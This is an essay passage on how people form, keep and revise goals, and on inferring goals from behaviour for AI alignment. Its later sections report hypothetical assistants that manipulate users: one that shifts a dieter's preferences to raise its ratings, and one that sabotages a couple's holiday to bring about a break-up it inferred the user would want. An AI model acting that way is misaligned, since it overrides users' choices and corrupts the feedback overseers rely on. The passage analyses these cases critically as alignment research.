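For effort, β is probably between 0.75 and 0.95. The novel-writer writes on Tuesday if her β is above 10/12, or about 0.83, so an average person in her position might or might not write. Present bias of this size matters when the cost comes now and the later benefit is only slightly larger, as with most single evenings spent on a long project. It will not stop anyone from doing something they find hugely worthwhile.

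Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky showing that the same reversal can often be explained by what a person has learned in the meantime. The novel-writer may stop writing on Tuesday because she is more tired than she expected. Had she known this on Sunday, she might have agreed that she should stop.

### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Robert Strotz described two ways to plan for changing preferences in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A person who expects to change her mind can remove the option that will tempt her, as Ulysses did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. Or she can allow for the change and choose the best plan she will actually follow. For example, a novelist who knows she won't write on weekday evenings can plan a shorter book and work on it on Saturday mornings.

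Removing an option works only if a person does it before their preference reverses. On day 0, the man with the two sums of money values the £100 at 10 and the £50 he would otherwise take at 7.1, so he would pay up to 2.9 to have the £50 option removed. After day 20, he would pay to get it back. An exponential discounter would never pay to lose an option, because he will not later choose anything he now wants to avoid.

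Self-binding does not require much insight. In 1974 the psychologist George Ainslie gave ten pigeons a choice between pecking a key for a little food at once and leaving it alone for more food a few seconds later. Most pecked it on over 95 per cent of trials. He then added a second key, offered earlier in the trial, whose only effect was to prevent the first from becoming available. Three of the ten learned to peck the second key consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect.

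The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples of people constraining their own later behaviour, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or giving the car keys to a friend before drinking. He also asked which of a person's successive selves other people ought to obey. Before labour, a woman may tell her doctor to refuse her an anaesthetic even if she begs for it, and then beg for it during labour. Her earlier request may not deserve priority just because she planned ahead, since she was not in pain when she made it and may have misjudged how bad the pain would be.

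Binding contracts help some people, but most turn them down. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven per cent accepted. Smokers offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference remained in a surprise test at one year.

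Some people may sign commitment contracts because they are too confident that they will succeed, rather than because they understand their own bias. Cerrone and colleagues point to an experiment by Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment.

### One evening as a precedent

Ainslie thought that people mostly control themselves without outside help, by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose that every Sunday the novel-writer can have television worth 50 straight away, or write and get satisfaction worth 100 the following Saturday, and that her k is 0.2 per day. Considered alone, tonight's television is worth 50 and tonight's writing is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 6) = 45.5, so she watches television. But suppose she thinks that whatever she does tonight she will also do on the next two Sundays:

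television: 50 + 20.8 + 13.2 = 84.0

writing: 45.5 + 27.8 + 20.0 = 93.2

She now chooses writing, although her tastes and her discount rate, k, are the same as before. The choice changes because she is comparing two series of evenings, and in the later ones both rewards are far enough away for the larger to look better.

In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller amounts of money soon and larger amounts later. The students were more willing to wait when a single choice applied to each of several weeks than when they chose separately for each week.

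Unlike the choices in that experiment, the novel-writer's are linked only because she believes they are. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning, objected that if tonight's choice is merely evidence about later Sundays, writing tonight to improve that evidence is a kind of magical thinking. Ainslie's best answer is that the choice also affects later ones. If she watches television tonight, she will be less confident next Sunday that holding out will lead anywhere, and so will have less reason to hold out. This seems right for people whose resolve depends on how well they expect to do, but it does not show that one evening is worth as much as the whole series.

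The same mechanism makes lapses damaging. Alan Marlatt, a psychologist who studied relapse, thought that a single drink often led to many more because the drinker took it as proof that he could not stop. People can protect a rule by allowing exceptions, but "except when I'm tired" would excuse someone writing a novel from working almost every evening. An exception for Christmas Day is safer because the date is fixed.

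### Plans and resolutions

Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. Someone who compared all her options afresh every hour would get little done, and other people could not make plans with her. Forming an intention avoids this by settling a question. Once the novel-writer has decided to write on Tuesdays, she only has to decide where to write and which chapter to work on. She also turns down a choir that rehearses on Tuesdays without comparing the two activities, because she cannot consistently intend to do both.

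Plans are useful even when there is no temptation to resist. If someone writing a novel is torn between a promotion and part-time work, a plan lets her choose one and base later decisions on it, without having to believe she has discovered a preference for it.

Specific plans seem to help people act on their intentions. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if it is nine o'clock, I will sit at my desk", and found that the plans improved success by about 0.65 standard deviations. That average probably overstates the effect. Carrera and colleagues (2018) had gym members choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks, but these members went no more often than those who had made no plan. Planning may help more with a single act that people tend to forget, such as getting a vaccination, than with one they have to repeat against their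 inclinations.

For those cases, Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), emphasised resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. He thinks temptation usually changes people's judgement as well as their desires. At nine o'clock the novel-writer thinks that she needs the rest and that tomorrow would do just as well. If she weighs the matter again, she will sincerely conclude that she should rest. The students who re-rated the features of a job to suit the one they were choosing did something similar.

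Holton thus sees willpower as largely the ability not to reconsider. The novel-writer can remind herself why she resolved to write, as long as she doesn't reopen the question of whether to write. He also redefines weakness of will as giving up resolutions too easily, rather than as acting against one's own judgement, as many philosophers had defined it. A woman who revises her judgement every evening at nine is weak-willed by Holton's definition, even though she never acts against her judgement.

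### When sticking to a plan is irrational

Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out. If it were, people could make any foolish act sensible by first deciding to do it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) gave an extreme example. A billionaire offers to pay a man a million dollars if the man intends, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make him ill for a day. He will receive the money before the time comes to drink and can keep it whether or not he drinks, so by the afternoon he would gain nothing by drinking.

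Bratman suggested that sticking to a plan against a present preference is reasonable when the person would later be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given in. The novel-writer passes this test because on Wednesday she will be glad that she wrote, but this man fails it because he would be sorry afterwards if he drank the toxin.

In Holton's view, a resolution should survive the desires it was meant to defeat, but not news that undermines its purpose. If the novel-writer's mother falls ill, or she finds after two years that she dislikes every part of writing, refusing to reconsider would be stubborn. Her tiredness is a harder case. The resolution was meant to withstand it, but she made the resolution with little idea of how writing feels when she is tired, so she also learns something from the first few Tuesdays. She would probably do best to wait until Sunday to reconsider,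 with those evenings in mind, rather than decide on Tuesday night.

People often persist with a goal because of what they have already spent on it, which is a bad reason. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) had a theatre sell season tickets at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to more of the plays, although everyone held the same ticket and nobody could get the money back. Similarly, a writer who has spent three years on a manuscript should count those years as a reason to continue only so far as they have left her with skill or good chapters.

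### People who make their goals

Plans and resolutions protect a goal that a person already has. Some philosophers think that people also make goals their own by deciding which of their desires to endorse.

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants to be moved by a different desire, while the other is happy to have his. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict's craving is in an important sense not his own, because he does not want it to guide what he does. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but never cares which of them it acts on.

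This gives the endorsement standard a definite structure, but Gary Watson (1975) pointed out that wanting to have a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should represent what the person wants any more than the craving does. If it also needs endorsing, the series of endorsements never ends. Frankfurt later answered that the series ends when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she is satisfied with her commitment and has no wish to change it, though few would-be novelists are wholehearted about how they spend their evenings.

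Christine Korsgaard goes further in *Self-Constitution* (2009), arguing that people become agents by choosing on principles they can stand by on other occasions, rather than being agents before they choose. On this view, the novel-writer becomes someone who can be said to have decided by keeping to her principle, because if she dropped it whenever she felt like doing something else, her choices would be no different from her strongest impulse winning.

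David Enoch (2006) objected that someone could ask why she should care about being an agent in this demanding sense, since she might be content to be something slightly less unified that still makes plans and enjoys life. Korsgaard's argument also faces a factual difficulty, because plenty of people who keep almost none of their resolutions go to work, bring up children and hold opinions. Unity therefore seems to come in degrees, and ordinary life does not require much of it. The argument is more convincing as an account of what people are trying to achieve when they keep a resolution.

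### Reading a goal into one's own past

Neither Frankfurt nor Korsgaard says much about where the contents of these commitments come from. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, suggests that evolution gives babies reflexes, fears and interests but cannot easily build in a concept such as "avoiding death". He proposes that people acquire many of their goals by looking back at what they have done, working out what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve, and adopting that aim. The agent is partly fictitious, but people who adopt its aim pursue it more deliberately, and they then interpret their new behaviour in the same way.

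One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, most Californian householders refused to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns, but about three-quarters of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks earlier agreed. They may have concluded from accepting the small sign that they were the sort of people who cared about road safety. Later studies have mostly found much smaller effects, and Benson-Tilsen notes that people sometimes do the reverse, treating one good deed as permission to skip the next. Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made and later act on it, fits the hypothesis better.

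He openly acknowledges the hypothesis's main weakness, that any behaviour fits many goals. Infants pay special attention to snakes but are not clearly afraid of them, while many adults are. Perhaps children notice their own interest and conclude that snakes are dangerous. But they could equally conclude that snakes are good to eat, and infants also stare at faces without growing up to fear them. Until someone specifies how people choose between interpretations, the hypothesis can explain almost anything after the event.

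Benson-Tilsen expects people to keep acting on the values they adopt even when nobody is watching, whereas people who adopted values only to impress others should drop them. An adopted goal should also be distinguishable from a habit. Suppose the novel-writer notices how often she picks up her phone to message a friend abroad. If this is only a habit, she will keep picking up her phone, but if she has concluded that the friendship matters to her, she may book a flight, which she has never done before. One commenter on the essay suggested looking for people who do something complex that surprises even themselves, that they have never seen anyone else do, and that nevertheless suits them. Such cases would count against the idea, but they are hard to find because almost any act can be made to fit an earlier pattern in hindsight.

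### How rarely people check their actions against their goals

Adopting a goal does not make people good at pursuing it. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon discusses an aspiring comedian who plans to improve by watching old episodes of *Garfield and Friends*. She thinks he has a goal in the limited sense that he tells people about it, looks for activities that seem to go with it, and will be disappointed if he fails. But unless he makes a point of it, he will not ask how he could tell whether he was getting funnier, find out how other comedians learned, or try several methods and keep the one that works.

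Salamon thinks people often fail to achieve their goals because most courses of action do little for any given goal, and nothing automatically steers people towards the few that would help. For example, some people train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. She compares this to a child who has not learned calculus and fails a calculus question without trying to, because most possible answers are wrong. She does not think a hidden fear of success is needed to explain these failures.

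Her essay rests on observation, and she is guessing when she estimates that perhaps 5 per cent of people could see the value of such checks once someone had pointed them out. Better evidence for the general idea comes from Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016), who combined 138 experiments that got people to monitor their progress towards a goal and found that this improved their results by about 0.4 standard deviations. If people already checked as often as was useful, prompting them should have made little difference.

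Some neglect of this kind is sensible, because checking takes time and a plan can't guide the novel-writer if she reconsiders it every evening. She could reasonably review her progress once a month, but in all these years she should have worked out how many evenings a novel takes.

### Choices that change the chooser

Plans and reviews both assume that a person can judge the result by her own standards, but some choices change those standards. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make certain major decisions in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they value most. Her main example is having a first child. A woman cannot know what this will be like for her until she does it, so she cannot say how much she will value it. Having the child may also change what she cares about, so it is unclear whether she should decide by her current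 values or her future ones.

Paul suggested that a person deciding whether to have a child could base the decision on whether she wants to discover who she would become. Others have replied that she could ask parents who used to be like her. Paul thinks that relying on their reports alone would mean giving up an authentic choice, although people seem to rely readily on such reports when a doctor tells them how other patients felt after an operation.

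In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Richard Pettigrew explains that he had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while his values as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes that a person in this position should treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves and choose on the group's behalf. In the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that the person should use his present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, but a weighted average of all his selves' utilities to judge how good it would be.

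Suppose a man thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he would take to fatherhood, in which case his future self would give adoption 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that he would not, in which case it would get 5. The expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The other scores are as follows:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Do not adopt | 6 | 6 | 7 |

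If he gives his past, present and future selves weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then

adopt: 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.0

do not adopt: 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

and he should stay childless. If he thinks that the future matters more, because most of his life is still to come, and uses weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, adoption wins by 7.3 to 6.7.

The main objection is that the weights decide the answer here, and there is no agreed way to set them. The answer also depends on the scores, which may not be comparable because a utility function has no natural unit. A 9 from a devoted father need not mean the same as a 9 from the man he is now. If both future scores are halved, the second set of weights favours staying childless, by 4.25 to 4.15. Economists have long had the same difficulty in adding up the welfare of different people.

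It is also doubtful that every future self's preferences should count. Imagine a pill that would make the novel-writer adore her phone and forget about books. Her future self would rate the pill very highly, so under Pettigrew's method she ought to take it if she gives that self enough weight. She could give less weight to selves whose values she rejects, but then she is deciding by her present values. The method still shows what someone has to assume to reach a given answer, and why two thoughtful people with the same beliefs might choose differently.

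Changing values also make Bratman's test of later regret less reliable. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's similar worry that someone nudged into a life-changing decision may approve of it afterwards only because the decision changed her values. Likewise, a man who forces himself through ten years of a career he dislikes may end up glad he did, because the career has left him valuing little else. Later approval is good evidence that an evening's writing was worthwhile, since one evening hardly changes anyone's values, but it is much weaker evidence that a decade in a career was.

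### Does a commitment that needs maintenance count as a stable goal?

A goal is stable if it stays the same over time, even if a person has to keep working to maintain it. Human body temperature is stable in the same way: the body keeps it near 37°C by constantly correcting it.

Acting to protect a goal is a sign that the goal exists. The blue-minimizing robot had no goal to protect, and it did nothing to prevent the change of lens. A woman who puts her phone in another room on Sunday, because she knows what she will want on Tuesday, is adjusting her behaviour so that she finishes a book. She meets the control standard partly because she acts to limit the damage from her shifting preferences.

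A long-lasting commitment is not always a stable goal. For example, a woman might plan to write a novel on Tuesday evenings. If she writes only to avoid losing a deposit, and would stop as soon as she got it back, only her wish to keep the money has lasted. If the novel becomes a novella, then a blog, then a general wish to be creative, she has kept a value but changed her goal several times. The best evidence is what she does after a lapse. If she misses six Tuesdays and moves her writing to Saturday mornings, her goal has survived even though her evening preferences have not changed. The goal has probably not survived if she just goes on telling people about the novel.

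## Can a person's goals be worked out from behaviour?

If we conclude that the would-be novelist who moves her writing to Saturday mornings wants to finish a book, we are assuming that people mostly act to get what they want, and that tiredness explains her missed Tuesdays. Without some such assumptions, her behaviour would fit almost any goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this claim. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to human observers too.

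### Goals and planners

Computer scientists use a method called inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from what they do. A program analyses someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a rule that gives each action in each situation a number. Most of these programs are built on the assumption that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption.

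They described a person as a combination of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and weaknesses. Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer has even more than this and already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Under that assumption, watching for longer cannot help.

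Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that whatever someone does to help a person, the loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with everything observed.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

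Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity, K, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short instruction. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy: K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c, where c is a small constant.
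2. Anyone who has the policy can use it to build absurd pairs with a short instruction. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner produces the policy regardless. In another, he gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. For these pairs, K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
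4. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image. If we reverse the sign of all the rewards and have the planner pursue the opposite of its rewards, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour is the same and the complexity is almost the same, but the person now wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant digits change what people will pay for chocolates more than what they will pay for wine. They could not prove that sensible pairs are more complex and called it a conjecture. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image is a problem, because a helper who chose it would work against everything the person wanted.

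A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, but they would already have to know which pair is sensible.

### The man who vows to diet and eats cake

Suppose a man tells his doctor on Monday that he is giving up cake, and on Thursday he eats a large slice at a colleague's leaving party. At least three readings fit both acts:

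| Reading | Why he vows | Why he eats the cake | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be healthy but is weak | He means it | He gives in to temptation | He asks his wife to stop buying cake |
| He wants cake and says what sounds good | He wants to please the doctor | It is what he wanted all along | He vows only in company, and crosses town for a good bakery |
| He wants nothing and reacts to cues | Doctors prompt him to make promises | He sees cake | He eats it even when he is full, and never looks for it when there is none in sight |

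Suppose we start with no favourite among the three, and then he asks his wife to stop buying cake. We think there is a 40 per cent chance that a weak-willed man who wants to be healthy would do this, and a 5 per cent chance under each of the other readings. The probability of the first reading rises from a third to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.8

But the 40 per cent came from what we believe about people who want to be healthy, not from watching this man. On the mirror-image reading, he wants to be ill but usually acts against his own wishes, and this predicts the request to his wife exactly as well. If we thought the mirror image was a million times less likely than the first reading at the start, no amount of evidence from his behaviour will change that, so we dismiss it because of what we assumed about people.

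Someone who favours the third reading can likewise claim that an empty cake tin prompts the man to talk to his wife. If we know his whole policy, this requires no extra assumption, even though it looks like cheating, because the list of cues and responses is just the policy.

A person's beliefs are unknown too: someone who eats cake may have thought it was sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of behaviour from what an agent wants to how it thinks the world works, and examines what the agent might do in new circumstances given that uncertainty.

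### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals to people without finding anything in their heads that corresponds to each one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a way to predict behaviour: treat someone as rational, work out what they ought to believe and want in their position, and expect them to act on those beliefs and desires. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description contains some errors.

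Dennett imagined a Martian who predicts human behaviour by calculating the movements of particles. A person who overhears a woman on the phone with her husband about him bringing his boss home to dinner can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and would be amazed at how easily the person made it.

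By this test, the man really wants to be healthy if assuming he has that goal lets us predict much else that he does, such as joining a gym in January. The absurd pairs predict nothing new, because we must know what he would do before we can write them down. This is a good answer for ordinary observers, who see only a small part of anyone's behaviour.

Predictive success cannot rule out the interpretation that a person has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them, because it predicts the same behaviour. Dennett's method excludes this interpretation only by assuming from the start that people are mostly rational. He also accepted that two quite different interpretations of a person might work equally well, and thought there would then be no deeper fact about which was right.

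### Adding psychology and speech

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers can't infer a person's goals from behaviour without "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They pointed out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

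One such assumption is that people usually describe their wishes honestly when they have nothing to gain by lying. Researchers could also train a program to learn the idea of wanting from thousands of examples that people have labelled, such as "he wants to go for a walk". The program would also learn the labellers' assumptions, including their mistakes. Choice blindness and the study of coffee drinkers suggest that people can sincerely give the wrong reason for what they do.

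*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic approach, which assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption, known as resource rationality, predicts which mistakes people will make, such as acting out of habit when planning would take too long, and gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. Reliably pursuing the opposite of what one wants saves no effort, so the assumption makes that explanation of a person's behaviour very unlikely.

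Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of a related idea, that biases were the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version avoids the second problem because it relies on present limits on thinking rather than on ancestral success. But it still gives more weight to the man's vow than to the slice of cake, because he thought about the vow for longer. Someone who thinks that people are most honest when they act on impulse would disagree.

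### Learning the biases along with the goal

Many programs that infer preferences assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing an option c is then proportional to

exp(λ × U(c))

where U is how much the person values the option and λ is how reliably he chooses well. If the man picks cake over fruit on four evenings out of five, the program concludes that he prefers cake. It treats his vow as irrelevant and the fifth evening as a slip.

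In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built programs that could infer biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, as well as goals. If a man chooses fruit when ordering for next week but cake when ordering for tonight, such a program can infer that he values his health but gives too much weight to the present. This works only for biases the programmers have thought of. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, from behaviour. But they still had to assume either that the planner was close to noisily rational, or that they knew people's real goals in some tasks.

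*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the person chooses badly at first but improves with experience. It proves that some methods of inferring what such a person wants are guaranteed to work, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If the man eats less cake each month, this approach would suggest that he wants to be healthy and is getting better at it. It would give the wrong answer about a man who was slowly giving up on his health.

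*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another proposal, from van der Laan and colleagues, which fixes a zero point for rewards. An observer can identify rewards exactly if they know of some way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. This is useful when there is an obvious neutral action, such as buying nothing, but the observer has to know that it is neutral before looking at the data.

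### Is there a fact about what he wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a list of what the man would do does not settle what he wants, though there may still be a fact about what he wants. By the control standard, he wants to be healthy if a picture of himself as healthy guides what he does, which is partly a fact about how his mind works. Two men could have the same policy even if such a picture guides only one of them, just as two calculators can give the same answers by different methods.

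Looking inside a man's head would not remove the need for assumptions, because we would still have to decide which processes count as wanting. But wanting something partly means being drawn towards it, so a state that reliably pushes him away from cake is poorly described as a desire for cake. This is a good reason to reject the mirror-image interpretation, although it comes from the meaning of "want" rather than from observation.

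In some cases people may have no definite goals to find, for instance if they construct their preferences when someone asks. Showing this takes evidence other than Armstrong and Mindermann's result, such as the experiments on preference reversals, because that result would hold even for someone whose goals were completely definite.

### Helping someone who wants different things

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, often treat a person as having one set of preferences. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay setting out researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, argues that this overlooks a central difficulty, which is that people want conflicting things and so may not be aligned even with themselves.

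Kulveit uses a simple model in which a person consists of several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and some process that combines the wants into an action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce. Suppose the dieter has one part that cares about pleasure and another that cares about health:

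| | Cake | A small slice | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Health | 1 | 5 | 9 |

If the strongest single pull decides, he eats the cake. If the parts bargain and pick the option with the highest product of their scores, he has a small slice, which scores 35, compared with 18 for the fruit and 10 for the cake. If his choices follow the strongest pull, an assistant that serves that process will order the cake, while one that replaces it with bargaining will order a small slice, which he has not asked for.

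A powerful assistant can go badly wrong either by taking a person's request at face value or by acting on what they would want after long reflection. In one of Kulveit's examples, a person asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant makes them care less about friends, family and sport. In another, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant works out that, after years of reflection, this person would want to leave the partner, so it books somewhere horrible to bring about the break-up.

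Giving every part more time and ability to think might not help either, because some wants are easier to work out than others and could gain influence for that reason alone. Kulveit also doubts that people's preferences about their own preferences would settle the matter, since many combinations of the two may be stable.

One commenter on the essay suggested that an AI system should do what people say and avoid causing damage. The reply was that almost anything carries some risk of damage, so a system that followed this rule strictly would do nothing. The model of parts is only a sketch and doesn't show that people contain separate agents. But the difficulty requires only that one person has conflicting wants, as the dieter does.

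### Systems that change what people want

Kulveit's assistant has to choose between wants that a person already has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider assistants whose actions also create new wants. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

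An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. On each of two evenings, an assistant suggests either salad or cake to the dieter, who rates the suggestion out of 10. If it suggests cake, it also tells him that people worry too much about sugar. On the first evening he still takes his vow seriously, so he would give salad 6 and cake 4. If he hears the reassurance, he changes his mind and from then on would give cake 10 and salad 3.

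| Who judges both evenings | Salad twice | Cake twice |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is each evening | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| The man as he was at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| The man after the reassurance | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An assistant trained to get the highest total rating will suggest cake, because his measured satisfaction rises from 12 to 14. It can do this without understanding manipulation, as long as it finds that this pattern of suggestions scores better.

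Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period resemble the first row, because people click on what they want at the time. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is closer to judging everything by a person's final preferences, since people rate an answer after reading it. Judging by final preferences gives a system an even stronger incentive to influence people. Eating salad twice leaves the man unchanged and scores 12, while eating cake twice scores 20.

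Looking less far ahead helps in this example. An assistant that considered only the first evening would suggest salad, which scores 6 against 4. But in other cases looking ahead is better. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the site less later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it.

Using the man's original preferences would also make the assistant suggest salad. But if he had been happy eating cake at first and later begun to worry about his health, the same rule would make the assistant talk him out of that worry. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

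They compared eight rules of this kind. Each either rewarded influence that people might object to or made the system so cautious that it often did nothing. They also noticed that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the story. The influence seems welcome if we replace the cake with piano lessons, which a boy dislikes until he learns to play. So, as with goals and planners, the structure of the problem does not determine which interpretation is right.

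These toy models show what a training method rewards, not how often real systems change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds affected the emotions they expressed. The effect was tiny, and the researchers chose the changes. The experiment shows that feeds can influence people slightly, but not that a system had learned to influence them because it was rewarded for it.

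### What should such a system aim for?

Satisfying a person's present preferences is the simplest target and leaves the person in charge, so a dieter who asks for cake gets it. But a person's present preferences can conflict, and a system that can influence people has an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Most of the other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. People also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request, which a simple comparison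 of two answers cannot record. Each person wrote only a few sentences, probably about the first things that came to mind. Their disagreement does not show that any one of them lacked a settled preference, but it is a good reason not to average their answers into one.

Some researchers would rather serve reflective preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. The idea works well when someone has a fact wrong. If the man wrongly thinks the cake is sugar-free, he would probably want the assistant to tell him.

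Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that not every change in values corrects a mistake. Suppose the man trains as a pastry chef and comes to care more about food than about living to ninety. He need not be any better or worse informed than before, so we can't decide whether to serve his old values or his new ones by asking what he would want with more information. The conclusions he reaches on reflection could also depend on what he considers first.

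Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help them harm others. Such an assistant would order the cake if the man asked, and perhaps mention his vow, but it would not try to persuade him that sugar is harmless. They argue that chatbot developers already do something similar, because they often ask people whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

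This approach depends on someone deciding what a good assistant does. A human assistant might think it rude to mention the vow, but a friend might think it unkind to keep quiet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards, but people could agree on bad ones, or a company could write them to suit itself. The assistant must still work out what the man values in order to respect it, so the approach only reduces the need to infer his goals.

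Kanwal and Tran want designers to limit how a system changes people's preferences, not only decide which preferences it should satisfy. They propose five constraints. The system should not worsen conflicts between a person's wants and deeper values, and the person should later endorse what happened. It should change preferences only so much and so fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep their options open when its estimate of what they want is uncertain.

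The assistant that recommended cake would pass the test of later endorsement, because the man ends up delighted. It might fail the test of factual accuracy, depending on what it told him about sugar, and a tight limit on influence would stop it from changing his mind. But the same limit could stop an assistant from helping an addict to quit. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline in cases like addiction, and suggest choosing one to suit the situation, such as a human tutor for an educational system. That choice requires judging which changes would be good for the person, and the limit was supposed to reduce the need for such judgements. They have not yet tested the proposal, and they leave open how to measure preferences and how much influence to allow.

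## Would an artificial agent without human defaults have goals of its own?

The novel-writer may have no plans on her wet Sunday, but she will soon get hungry or bored, or pick up a magazine out of habit. Defaults like these keep people acting even when they have no goal. An artificial agent need not have any of them, so it is not obvious what would make it act.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks nothing would make a chatbot act unprompted. If nobody asks chatbots anything, he writes in *What Does AI Want?*, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". Others expect a capable artificial agent to settle on one goal and defend it, or to pick up many goals that depend on the situation.

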